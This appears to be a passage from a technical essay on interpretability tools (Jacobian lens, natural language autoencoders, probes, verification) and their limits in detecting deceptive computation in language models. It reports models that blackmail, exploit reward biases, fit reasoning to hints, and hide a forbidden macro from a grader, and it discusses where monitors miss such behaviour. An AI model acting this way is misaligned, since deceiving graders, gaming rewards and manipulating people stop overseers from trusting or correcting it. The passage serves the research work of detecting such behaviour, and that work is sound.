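$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

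Norm rescales the vector, the matrix $W_U$ turns the last layer's activations into a score for every token, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Users normally look only at the top few tokens. The older logit lens does the same without $J_\ell$ and works less well in earlier layers, where the model represents information in a different format.

Such a reader cannot distinguish two activations that give the same top words. The averaging also loses information, as the four-state machine shows. For values of 0 and 1, $x \ \text{XOR}\ m$ equals $x + m - 2xm$, so the effect of a small change in $m$ on the report is $1 - 2x$, which is $+1$ if the door is open and $-1$ if it is locked. If half of all doors are locked, the average effect is zero. The average effect of $x$ is 0.9998 if $g = 1$ and the trigger appears on one input in 10,000. A lens built from this report alone would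 therefore detect $x$ and miss $m$ completely, although $m$ affects the report on every input.

Whether the lens detects $m$ depends on the inputs. If only one door in 100 is locked, the average effect of $m$ is 0.98 and the lens detects it. The actual lens also covers every token in the vocabulary, so it could detect $m$ if $m$ made the model more likely to say "trick" in some other context. It has displayed words like this in models with hidden aims. The averaging is meant to separate a general tendency to say a word from its use in a particular prompt, but it can also hide a state whose effects change direction from one context to another.

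### How much of the activation the word list covers

The J-space is the paper's name for the part of an activation that a few of these word directions can reconstruct. About 25 words are typically active at a time in the middle layers, and together they account for at most 10 per cent of the variance. The J-space is therefore a very poor summary by the usual measure, variance explained, but it contains most of what matters for some questions.

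In one experiment, the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split each item's representation into its J-space part, which accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and the rest. They then replaced one part with the corresponding part of another item's representation, scaling both kinds of change to the same size. Swapping the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the rest. The J-space part therefore had most of the influence on what the model reported, which is further evidence that variance is a poor measure of importance.

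Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) also reports the effect of removing the ten most active word directions at every position over a range of layers, except for words the model was about to say. The model could still write fluently, answer multiple-choice questions, judge the sentiment of a text and find answers in a passage. Under the strongest version of the treatment, its accuracy fell to nearly zero on questions that require an unstated intermediate step, such as the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Its summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Its performance in mathematics fell much less if it could write out its working. The paper describes the remaining capabilities as automatic and the lost ones as higher-order.

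The lens can display information in one task and miss the same information in another. In one experiment, the model continued text whose lines were roughly equal in width. It broke its own lines in about the right places, which requires information about how many characters a line contains, but no numbers appeared in the lens's word list. When asked how long a line was, the model answered "46", and numbers appeared in the list at twenty positions. Replacing the forties with the sixties in the J-space changed this answer to "65" but didn't affect where the model broke its lines. So two activations can represent different character counts and lead to different line breaks while the lens displays the same words for both.

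A list of words also doesn't show how the words relate to each other, even if *spider*, *legs* and *eight* all appear in it. Many concepts have no single token. "Prompt injection", for instance, appears as two separate words that the reader has to combine. In roughly the first third of the layers, the list is mostly noise.

### Objections to the lens

In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, Hoel objects that the whole analysis depends on reportability, since the lens defines its directions by their effect on words. He is mainly attacking the comparison with consciousness, but his objection also matters for coarse-graining, because the lens leaves out any difference that never makes a word more or less likely, even if that difference matters for something else the network does. The evidence that the J-space affects multi-step reasoning partly answers his objection, because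 the swapped word in those cases appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

*Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, a newsletter article, reports two more of Hoel's objections: the older logit lens already captures much of the same structure, a point also made in the Anthropic paper, and open models don't show the clear division into early, middle and output layers that the paper describes for Claude. But the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda independently replicated some of the findings on an open model, in work included in a set of invited commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026).

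Whether the list is complete probably matters more than where the layer boundaries fall. The swaps are good evidence that words on the list can influence the answer, but there is no comparable evidence that the list includes everything of interest, and the line-break experiment is a clear counterexample. According to the paper, a well-practised misaligned behaviour might also bypass the J-space. Finding a suspicious word is therefore much more informative than finding none.

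### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in a few short paragraphs, so it can express relations that a list of words can't. It consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser writes a description of an activation vector, and the reconstructor tries to reproduce the vector from the description alone. Reinforcement learning then trains the verbaliser to write descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

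All activations with the same description fall into one cell, and the reconstructor assigns a single vector to that cell. The verbaliser's wording is partly random, so the same activation can also get different descriptions. The map from activations to descriptions is therefore a function only if one fixes the random choices.

The training goal doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. After this stage alone, the models usually explain 30 to 40 per cent of the variance, and reinforcement learning raises the figure to between 60 and 80. When they left out the first stage, some verbalisers ended up writing garbled text while the score still improved.

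Even at the best of these scores, 80 per cent, a fifth of the variance is missing. In the time-of-day example, the variable $m$ had 0.008 per cent of the variance, 2,500 times less than the missing fifth. A description could omit such a variable entirely with almost no effect on the score.

The descriptions also contain many false statements. In one of Anthropic's examples, the description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which didn't occur in the text. In another, the text was about Korean historical records, and the description named a source that the text never mentioned. Statements about the general theme were right more often than statements about names and details, and statements that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Anthropic therefore recommends reading for themes and checking important findings by other methods.

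Deleting true statements increased the reconstructor's error more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular statement was false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for information hidden in the wording that a human reader would miss. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced the variance explained only slightly, so they found little sign of it.

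A more direct test of a description is to edit it and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet that it would normally end with "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the end of the first line mentioned rabbits. The team changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. In about half of the attempts, the couplet then ended in "mouse" or "house". Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction from the edited text did not work on Opus 4.6, though it did on the older Claude Haiku 3.5 at a different layer. The description contained information that influences the rhyme, but the reconstructed vector was not a full substitute for the original.

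### Good reconstructions from false descriptions

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) tested how much the result depends on the summaries used at the start. The experimenters trained autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. For one autoencoder, they had Claude write its best guesses as usual, and for another, they told Claude to make every statement false. A Claude model then split the descriptions into separate claims and judged whether each was true of the text.

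| Summaries used at the start | Variance explained before reinforcement learning | Variance explained after | Claims judged true before | Claims judged true after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 61% | 70% | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false statements | 33% | 68% | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders had almost the same reconstruction score, but one made about eleven times as many true claims as the other. In the normal autoencoder, reinforcement learning improved the score but made the descriptions less accurate. Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 had a lower score, 61 per cent, but 64 per cent of its claims about themes were true. The experiment used one fairly small model and limited training data, so the rates may not carry over to larger models. But it shows that an autoencoder can get a good reconstruction score even when its descriptions are almost entirely false.

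Training did remove false material that served no purpose. When the experimenters ended every initial summary with a demand that Carthage be destroyed, the sentence disappeared within 100 training steps. It was the same for every activation, and the descriptions had a length limit, so it took up space that could have held useful information. A false statement that varies with the activation can itself carry useful information.

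This may be partly because the descriptions usually quote the last word of the text correctly, even when everything else is wrong. An autoencoder trained with only the final paragraph of each summary, which is about that word, still reached 67 per cent. Most of the score may therefore come from information that anyone could read from the input. The false statements might also follow a consistent pattern that the reconstructor learns to decode.

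Simple algebra shows why the score can't rule this out. Let $A$ be the verbaliser, $R$ the reconstructor and $\pi$ any rule that exchanges descriptions one for one, for example by swapping "dog" and "cat" wherever they occur. If $A$ is followed by $\pi$, and $R$ first reverses the exchange, then

$$R\big(\pi^{-1}(\pi(A(h)))\big) = R(A(h))$$

If the two models change together so that every text about dogs gets a description about cats, the reconstruction and its score stay the same, and the activations fall into the same cells. Reconstruction error depends on which activations share a description, not on what the description says, so the meaning of the descriptions must come from the initial summaries and the two models' earlier training on language.

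Readers can check a statement about the input text by looking at the text, but they have no such reference for statements about what the model is computing or intends to do, which are the ones they would most want from a tool like this.

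## Honest and deceptive computation behind the same output

Whether a network is deceiving someone depends on how it produces its output. A false statement can come from a mistake, a role the network is playing, an instruction to say something false, or an attempt to mislead. People would respond differently to each of these, so a coarse-grained model meant to detect deception has to distinguish them. Which internal distinctions it must keep depends on how one defines deception.

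### Falsehoods, lies and strategic deception

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. They distinguish it from simpler behaviour using a scale from animal research. A stick insect misleads predators with its body and can't stop doing so. An opossum plays dead by instinct, but only when it feels threatened. A poker player bluffs to give the opponent a false belief, and would play differently against an opponent who would react differently. Only the poker player deceives strategically. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice probably resembles the opossum, as does the four-state machine, whose trigger flips the report no matter who reads it.

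*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) counts a model as lying if it makes a false statement that it believes, in that context, to be false, whatever its aim. This definition leaves out deception by true statements, as when a car seller answers a question about the brakes by praising the tyres. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) defines deceit more narrowly. The output must misrepresent information the system has, and the system must intend both to mislead and to achieve an objective, which may come from the prompt.

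| What someone wants to detect | What the summary has to keep |
|---|---|
| A false statement | The statement and the fact it is about |
| A lie | The statement, the fact, and what the model believes about it |
| Strategic deception | What the model expects the listener to believe, and whether this influences what it says |
| A deceptive goal that neither the prompt nor training supplied | Where the goal came from, which the model's current state need not reveal |

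The fact that a statement describes is usually outside the network, and then internal states alone can't determine whether the statement is false, just as the quiz contestant's win depended on whether her beliefs matched the world. Suppose the four-state machine has a faulty sensor, so that $x$ sometimes differs from the real state of the door. When the sensor is wrong and $m = 0$, the report is an honest error. When it is wrong and $m = 1$, the report is true because the machine reports the opposite of the wrong value it recorded. Sorting runs by whether the report is true would put this run among the honest ones.

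Shkolnikov illustrates the role of intent with a device that tosses two coins. One coin determines whether the device outputs a plan to make an insider trade, and the other whether it outputs a plan to admit the trade. A quarter of the time the output is a plan to trade and conceal it, but nothing in the device selects concealment for its effect on anyone. To test whether a model selects concealment for its effect, Shkolnikov compares two false reports. Denying a trade that took place protects the profit, while confessing to a trade that never happened gains nothing. A model that favours only the profitable falsehood is probably responding to the advantage. The comparison should use the model's scores for the possible answers, since random sampling can produce a false answer that the model scored as unlikely.

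### Role-play, instructions and changed beliefs

Many tests get models to say false things by giving them a role. In one scenario from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent who knows about a security breach, and the President asks whether there has been one. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied it, but surrounded the denial with descriptions of its upright posture and steady voice. Smith and colleagues think this suggests the model was writing fiction. When they told it to stop role-playing, it almost always went back to describing itself as Gemini.

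The model behaved differently when the system prompt identified it as Qwen, another company's model. It rarely stopped claiming to be Qwen under ordinary follow-up questions, so the prompt may have changed what it believed about itself. In that case, "I am Qwen" would be an error rather than a lie. Many datasets label a statement as a lie because the model contradicts it in another context, which assumes that the model's belief is the same in both contexts.

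Apparent deception can also be a clumsy way of following instructions. One early dataset paired a biology question with a statement that the correct answer would help the user do serious harm, and allowed only a one-letter reply. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately obstructing the user. A model trying to fool the user is unlikely to announce it, although Smith and colleagues acknowledge that Gemma might have wanted to deceive but been unable to suppress the disclaimer.

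### One written number from two computations

In Anthropic's 2025 circuit study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model wrote the same intermediate step in two problems but arrived at it differently. When asked to multiply the square root of 0.64 by 5, it wrote 0.8 for the root, and the attribution graph showed that it had calculated this value. The other problem was to multiply 5 by the cosine of a large number, which the model could not work out, and the user mentioned having got 4. The model again wrote 0.8, but the graph traced this value to the user's answer, since 0.8 times 5 is 4. Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, describes Claude as deciding on the final number first and then working out the steps.

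A coarse-grained model may group the two computations together if it only has to predict what the network wrote, but it must separate them to predict what the network would have written had the user claimed a different answer. In the example, the network's reasoning is fitted to a hint. This misleads anyone who takes the steps at face value, but it doesn't show that the network was trying to mislead.

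A few prompts can't show how common this is. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) studied it in several model families and datasets by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. The models often moved towards the hinted option and wrote justifications that never mentioned the hint. Probes on the residual stream could predict this before the model wrote any reasoning, and could detect it when the text gave little sign of it.

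Probes can decode information that a model doesn't use, so *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) combines them with steering, which pushes activations along a chosen direction. The paper concludes that instruction-tuned models often determine their answer before they start writing their reasoning.

A correct answer can still mislead users about its source. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 491 even though its rigged calculator had returned 492. The answer was correct, but a user would have assumed it came from the calculator. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the model noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. In a similar case, the Jacobian lens displayed *hiding* even before the wrong result came back, probably because the system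 prompt described tool calls as private. A word related to concealment may therefore reflect the instructions rather than a plan to deceive.

### Suspicion of being tested

Safety tests are informative only if models behave in them as they would in real use. A model may refuse a harmful request because of the harm or because the request looks like a test. The output is the same, but the two computations lead to different predictions about what the model will do outside the test.

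Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their autoencoder to look for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested without saying so. They took transcripts from 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities, and chose 50 random response tokens in each transcript. A grader then read the description of the activation at each token, and the transcript counted as suspicious if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. On 186 descriptions, the grader agreed with the researchers' own judgements 97 per cent of the time. Because one description is enough to flag a transcript, a grader that wrongly flagged one description in a thousand would wrongly flag about 5 per cent of transcripts. The results therefore need to be compared with real use, where the rule flagged only 2 of 50 coding sessions, both about designing evaluations.

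The rate exceeded 5 per cent in 10 of the 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. Anthropic reports rates of 16 per cent in a test of destructive actions during coding and 26 per cent on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with less than 1 per cent in real conversations on claude.ai.

Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers made three comparisons in which its suspicion should differ. The first compared evaluations with real use. The second used steering with a direction derived from prompts that announce a test. Adding the direction raised measured suspicion in all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered measured suspicion. For the third, they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. Measured suspicion fell or stayed the same in all eleven, though several of the differences were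 within noise. The steering result mainly shows that the descriptions respond to a signal the researchers added. The rewritten prompts are better evidence about the model's own suspicion, because they changed only the input.

The percentages do not measure how strongly the model believed it was being tested. In one evaluation, where the model had an opportunity for blackmail, suspicion showed up less often in the autoencoder's output than in the model's own statements. Fifty random tokens from a response of several thousand can easily miss the relevant passage.

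### Deleting the suspicion

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports an experiment on whether a model's suspicion that a scenario is fake affects its behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learns of an executive's affair and of his plan to shut the assistant down that day. The lens displayed *fake* and *fictional* early in the prompt, and *leverage* and *threatening* later, before the model had written anything. The researchers removed the directions for *fake*, *scenario*, *simulation* and similar words from the middle layers. They ran six versions of the prompt 30 times each, with and without the removal.

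Deleting the directions reduced the share of runs in which the model's written reasoning called the situation a test from 71 to 3 per cent, and raised blackmail attempts from 0 of 180 to 13 of 180. The directions therefore helped cause some of the harmless outcomes. In the other 167 runs the model still declined, usually because it considered blackmail wrong. A summary that records only "did not blackmail" merges runs that were harmless because the model suspected a test with runs that would have been harmless without that suspicion.

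The word *fake* also shows that one readable label can cover very different things. In the blackmail test, it marks a suspicion that the situation is artificial. When Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results, *fake* marked its correct recognition that someone else was deceiving it. When Opus 4.6 couldn't find a bug in some code and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery, *fake* marked the model's own fabrication. Counting occurrences of the word without reading the context would therefore group cases where the model is deceiving someone with cases where it is the target of deception.

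### Hidden aims behind ordinary answers

The Opus examples are individual transcripts, so they don't show how often such words appear when a model behaves honestly. Models with known training allow this comparison. One had learned to exploit the supposed biases of the systems that score its answers and to conceal this. The lens showed *reward* and *bias* among the top 25 words even on prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?", while neither word appeared on any prompt in a baseline model. Both models give the product as 391, which can be computed without the hidden aim.

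Another model had learned to cheat on programming tasks. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, *fraud*, *trick* and *secretly* were common near the top of its word list and almost absent from a baseline's. But the words had already appeared when the model had been trained on synthetic documents about cheating and not yet rewarded for cheating. Some of the prompts also contained no test to cheat on. The words are good evidence that training had affected the model, but weaker evidence that it was deceiving anyone in those answers.

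An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gives more direct evidence about a reason the model left unstated. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while its system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. As in the couplet experiment with the rabbit and the mouse, the team edited the autoencoder's description and steered the model with the difference. This time they changed "reward" to "penalty" at one token of that code. Odd answers became more frequent than after adding a random vector. The edited description contained no new answer, so the edit probably changed the model's choice of number by changing how it represented the reward.

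### Representations of truth under an instruction to lie

*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested how models judge factual statements as true or false under an honest, a deceptive and a neutral prompt. On simple affirmative statements, Llama-3.1-8B was right 97 per cent of the time when told to be honest and 10 per cent when told to deceive. For Gemma-2-9B, the figures were 98 and 16 per cent. Linear probes could predict the instructed answer under all three prompts, and did so best around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma.

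Long and colleagues infer that the models keep the truth intact and switch the answer in later layers, but concede that their probes can't prove this causally. The probes actually leave a more basic question open. Under the deceptive prompt, the instructed answer is always the opposite of the truth:

$$y = 1 - x$$

If a probe's score $w \cdot h + b$ is positive for true statements under the deceptive prompt, then $-(w \cdot h + b)$ is positive whenever the instructed answer is "True". Since the team trained separate probes for each prompt, a probe's accuracy under the deceptive prompt can't show whether the activations represent the truth or the instructed answer. Training a probe under the honest prompt and applying it under the deceptive one would help, because its score would then follow either the truth or the answer.

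The paper also compared average sparse autoencoder features between prompts. In Llama, the features were similar under the honest and neutral prompts but shifted sharply around layers 10 to 15 under the deceptive prompt. The shift could reflect a change in how the model processes the statement, or partly just the presence of words like "dishonest" in the prompt. It also appeared for varied, open-domain claims, where a plot of the first two principal components no longer separated true statements from false ones.

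To rule out ignorance as the reason for a false denial, *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) first uses a neutral question to check that a customer-service model can correctly state what the customer is entitled to. The model then responds to the customer under either a business incentive to deny the claim or an explicit instruction to lie. Of the 18 models tested, some rarely made false claims under the incentive alone, while others made them in several domains. Explicit instructions increased lying in most of the models.

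A small additional experiment applied the Jacobian lens to two models to see whether the customer's entitlement stayed readable. In one, the lens output before the response still depended on what the customer was owed. In both, the signal at the moment of decision was weaker when the prompt explicitly called for deception. The information may still have been present, since the lens can miss information that a model uses, as it did with the line lengths.

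### Where a reasoning trace commits to deceiving

Some models write out long reasoning before they answer, and a decision to deceive may form along the way. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, locate it by cutting a trace after sentence $k$, letting the model continue from there 50 times, and counting deceptive endings:

$$\hat p(k) = \frac{\text{deceptive endings after sentence } k}{50}$$

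Two beginnings count as equivalent if they are equally likely to end in deception. The resulting classes resemble the causal states of computational mechanics, except that they predict only whether the text ends in deception. A commitment point is a sentence that raises the probability of deception by more than 0.3, which is about three standard errors when probabilities are estimated from 50 continuations.

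The experiments covered 100,000 traces from four models in five settings, including a card game with bluffing and a used-car sale. The prompts never asked for deception but made it profitable. Commitment points occurred in 58 per cent of deceptive traces from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 16 per cent of those from GPT-OSS-20B, with the other two models in between. On average, the first commitment point came between 57 and 67 per cent of the way through the reasoning. For three of the four models, most deceptive traces contained no single sentence that met the threshold.

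Random sampling may itself determine whether a model answers honestly or deceptively. Shkolnikov illustrates this with a game in which a model is asked to secretly choose a number, replies only "DONE", and reveals the number later. If every step before the reveal is deterministic, the model's state is identical in every game. A randomly sampled reveal can still give different numbers, so the model can't have chosen the revealed number in advance. Similarly, if half the continuations from some sentence are honest and half are deceptive, the model's state at that point doesn't determine which will follow. If the model later explains its choice, the explanation is no evidence that it had already chosen at that point.

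The text of a model's reasoning often gives little sign that it will end in deception. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models moral dilemmas, such as whether to accept praise for a colleague's work, and asked for a recommendation. Another model then read Gemma 27B's reasoning, cut off before it revealed the decision, and predicted what Gemma would recommend. It was right for about 97 per cent of traces that ended in honesty and 53 per cent of those that ended in deception. Its predictions were not random, although Yuan and colleagues call the lower figure chance level. Half of the traces were of each kind, so about 95 per cent of its predictions of deception were correct ($0.53 / (0.53 + 0.03)$). But it mistook nearly half of the deceptive traces for honest ones.

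The team also found that rephrasing the dilemma, resampling the answer or adding noise to the activations flips deceptive recommendations more easily than honest ones. They suggest that deception occupies smaller regions of activation space. The resampling result may simply reflect that rarer answers tend to flip more often. If every answer were honest with probability 0.8, a deceptive answer would flip 80 per cent of the time on a second draw and an honest one 20 per cent. But if the regions really are smaller, a summary that merges nearby activations could easily put a deceptive region in the same cell as honest activations.

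### Uncertain labels

All of these methods need examples correctly labelled as honest or deceptive. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have enough of these examples, because such a label is a claim about beliefs and goals. Observers can usually guess an animal's goal, such as food, and infer its beliefs from what it does, but both are uncertain for a language model. In a plain conversation, the model also takes no actions that could contradict its words.

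Even when labels follow automatically from the situation, an honest mistake can be labeled deceptive. In one of Merrill and Srivastava's settings, a guide who is paid for each instruction directs someone through a maze, and any move off the shortest path counts as deceptive, even if the guide simply misread the maze.

Cooney and colleagues responded by building models whose beliefs they could check. They trained 13 variants of two Qwen models, each with a hidden behaviour that it discusses in its written reasoning but denies in its answers. One variant believes the user is a woman. It uses feminine forms when it translates the user's sentences into French, but says it has no information about the user's gender when asked. The translations are much better evidence of a belief than a trained false answer would be, because they show the belief affecting an unrelated task. The team also examined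 seven families of models that others had trained to deceive, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly lied about.

On lies requested by a prompt, the detectors in the study had a median balanced accuracy between 0.81 and 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. On the trained models, two detectors based on earlier work fell to 0.52 and 0.50. A new probe, which reads activations after a follow-up question about lying, reached 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the team had selected models whose reasoning reveals the belief.

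That bias is hard to avoid because verifying that a model secretly believes something is itself a form of lie detection, so verified examples include only lies that some method can already detect. Training can also alter the internal signals, so a detector that works on one model may fail on the next.

Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. They think a detector could still plausibly serve as one of several auditing tools, where it only has to respond to something that tends to accompany bad behaviour. For that purpose, it matters less whether each example is a lie, an act or a reflex.

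### Deception without a shared internal state

Even if the labels were certain, there would be another problem, which Smith and colleagues describe as tacit deception. A system's behaviour can follow a pattern that no internal state represents. For example, a chess program may often win by discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another, and an opponent can learn to expect them. But the program may search through possible moves and pick the best without representing discovered attacks internally.

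A program that sells used cars might choose each statement by predicting how likely a sale is after each thing it could say. If it gives "the gearbox is sound" 0.7 and "the gearbox needs repair" 0.2, it says the gearbox is sound, without ever looking up the gearbox's condition. If 30 per cent of the gearboxes are faulty, 30 per cent of these assurances are false. The program's internal state is the same for a sound gearbox as for a faulty one, so no partition of its states, however fine, can separate the true assurances from the false ones. The program is misleading because it would have said the same thing whatever the gearbox's condition, and one can see this only by comparing several cases.

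The program doesn't lie by Cooney and colleagues' definition, since it has no belief about the gearbox. It is less clear whether the program deceives strategically. Smith and colleagues attribute beliefs to a system to the extent that doing so helps predict its behaviour. On this view, a system could have an aim without any particular state that represents that aim.

The objection is weaker if the program knows the facts. Suppose it looks up the gearbox to estimate repair costs for its owner. Its state then depends on whether the gearbox is sound or faulty, so a summary that keeps both this information and the program's statement can identify false assurances. The program might still contain nothing that represents an aim to mislead the buyer. It can therefore be possible to detect known falsehoods without being able to detect intent, but this method misses sellers who mislead with true statements.

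There is also some evidence for shared mechanisms in real models. Merrill and Srivastava selected sets of attention heads in one setting, less than a tenth of the total, and found that patching them reduced commitment to deception in the other settings. This is better evidence than a probe provides, because it comes from an intervention and carries over to new situations. The result may be limited to models that reason in writing, and the heads might support planning in general. Smith and colleagues consider the chess program's kind of search not very plausible for language models, and use it only to show that patterns without a shared cause are possible.

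They also pointed out in 2025 that models had to write out complicated deceptive plans to carry them out, which gives detectors a shared feature to look for. A later audit makes this less reassuring. Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a task that prohibited macros, then set a variable to indicate that it had used none. The autoencoder described this as a trick to mislead a grader, but the model's text contained none of that reasoning.

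A summary can also describe how a model's answers change when an experimenter varies the facts, the reward or what the listener knows, instead of partitioning single activations. The car-selling program fails such a test because its statement is the same whatever the gearbox's condition. Shkolnikov ran experiments of this kind on two families of open models and found that changing what the listener knew could change a model's preference for a misleading answer. In other experiments, models behaved in ways that looked deceptive but lacked the mechanism that the behaviour suggested.

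## Finding out whether a discarded distinction mattered

People usually choose a summary before they know which distinctions will matter, so they need ways to check it afterwards. One way is counterexample-guided refinement, which Edmund Clarke and colleagues introduced in 2000 to check whether a large program can do something forbidden. It starts with an over-approximation, a coarse model that allows everything the program can do and usually more. Checking this model can produce false alarms but can't miss a real violation, and each false alarm reveals a distinction that the model lacks.

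### Splitting where a false alarm occurs

Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, adapted the method to neural networks. The user supplies a network $N$ with one numerical output, a range of inputs, and a limit $c$ that the output must never exceed. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Merge neurons to get a smaller network $\bar N$ whose output is never below the original's, so that $N(x) \le \bar N(x)$ for every input $x$ in the range.
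2. Run a verifier, a program that reasons about the whole range of inputs instead of sampling from it, to find out whether $\bar N$ can exceed $c$. If it can't, neither can $N$, and the proof is complete.
3. If $\bar N$ can exceed $c$, the verifier returns an input on which it does. Run $N$ on that input. If $N$ exceeds $c$ too, the violation is real.
4. If it doesn't, the alarm is false. Split a merged neuron to rule out this alarm, and return to step 2.

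Only neurons of the same type may merge. A neuron's type depends on whether its outgoing weights are positive or negative and whether raising its value raises or lowers the output. A neuron with mixed effects must first be split into up to four copies, each with a single type. In *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (2022), the merged neuron gets the sum of the old outgoing weights and either the largest or the smallest of the old incoming weights, depending on the type.

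A small network shows how this works. It has two inputs between 0 and 1 and three hidden neurons, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0:

$$A = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad B = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - 0.8\,x_2), \quad C = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad N = A + B + C$$

Suppose we want to prove that the output never exceeds 2.5. Merging all three neurons gives $3\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$, which reaches 6 when both inputs are 1. The original network outputs only 0.2 there, so this is a false alarm. Splitting off $C$ gives $2\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 0.8\,x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$, which never exceeds 2. This proves the bound with $A$ and $B$ still merged, although they compute different things. The procedure stops once the bound is proved, whereas partition refinement would have kept splitting until the summary predicted the output exactly.

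### Covering every case or fitting the average

Most summaries of neural networks aim to fit typical behaviour, so they can miss rare behaviour that an over-approximation must include. For the four-state machine, the rule $y = x$ omits $g$ but still fits well on average if the trigger is rare. An over-approximation without $g$ has to cover every case, so it must allow both a true and a false report whenever the trigger is present. A verifier that uses it to check whether reports are always true will raise an alarm on an input with the trigger, and running the machine on that input shows whether the alarm is real. The violation is real if $g = 1$, but if $g = 0$ the alarm is false and the summary needs $g$ to avoid it. The verifier raises the alarm however rare the trigger is, because it doesn't sample inputs.

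Elboher and colleagues tested their method on networks from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision avoidance system. In most cases, the verifier performed clearly better with merging than without it. *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022) added the option of deleting a neuron, and chose each refinement by how much accuracy it would regain on the false alarm.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) uses merged networks to explain individual predictions. Each explanation is a set of input features, such as pixels, that is sufficient to fix the prediction however the other features vary within a given range. In a small example, the input (0, 1, 1) scores 15 for one class and 46 for another. When the second and third features are fixed and the first varies from 0 to 1, the scores stay within 15 to 22 and 46 to 55, so those two features are sufficient. A set that is sufficient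 for the merged network is provably sufficient for the original, but a set that is insufficient for the merged network may still be sufficient for the original, so the merged network has to be refined to find out. Coarser networks give larger explanations because more features must be fixed to guarantee the same prediction. Methods that sample inputs instead of proving sufficiency mostly returned sets that were not sufficient.

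*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies the same approach to circuits, using verifiers to find subnetworks of vision models that provably agree with the full model over a continuous region of inputs, or while the activations outside the circuit vary over a continuous range. These circuits had much stronger robustness guarantees than those found by standard methods.

These proofs take a lot of computation. Verification is NP-complete even for simple networks, so the time can grow exponentially with the network's size, and refinement may restore the whole network. The ACAS Xu networks have only a few hundred neurons each. The user also has to state the forbidden behaviour as a mathematical condition on inputs and outputs. This is possible for "the output exceeds 2.5" and for the four-state machine's reports, but nobody has done it for deception in a language model.

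### The same output for an unusual reason

Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to avoid this requirement. Paul Christiano described it in 2022 in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. In his example, an AI system predicts what cameras will show in a vault that contains a diamond. In all the training examples, the diamond appears on camera because it is there. If a thief tampers with the cameras, the system may correctly predict the same images for a different reason. The aim is to detect that the reason has changed without describing either reason in words.

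More formally, let $f(x)$ be some property of the model's output, such as whether the diamond appears safe, and let $\mathbb{E}[f]$ be its average over a trusted set of inputs. For a new input $x^*$, one asks how much of the deviation

$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$$

comes from the mechanisms that explain the variation within the trusted set. This differs from looking for unusual inputs, because a model can process a strange input in the normal way or an ordinary input in an abnormal way.

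Christiano proposed several test cases in which both mechanisms are known. One uses the Game of Life, with two sensors on a 100 by 100 grid. In training, whenever the second sensor responds exactly 200 steps after the first, a single glider has passed both. The detector should flag cases where two separate gliders produce the same timing by chance. Another uses backdoors, triggers that someone has secretly trained a network to respond to.

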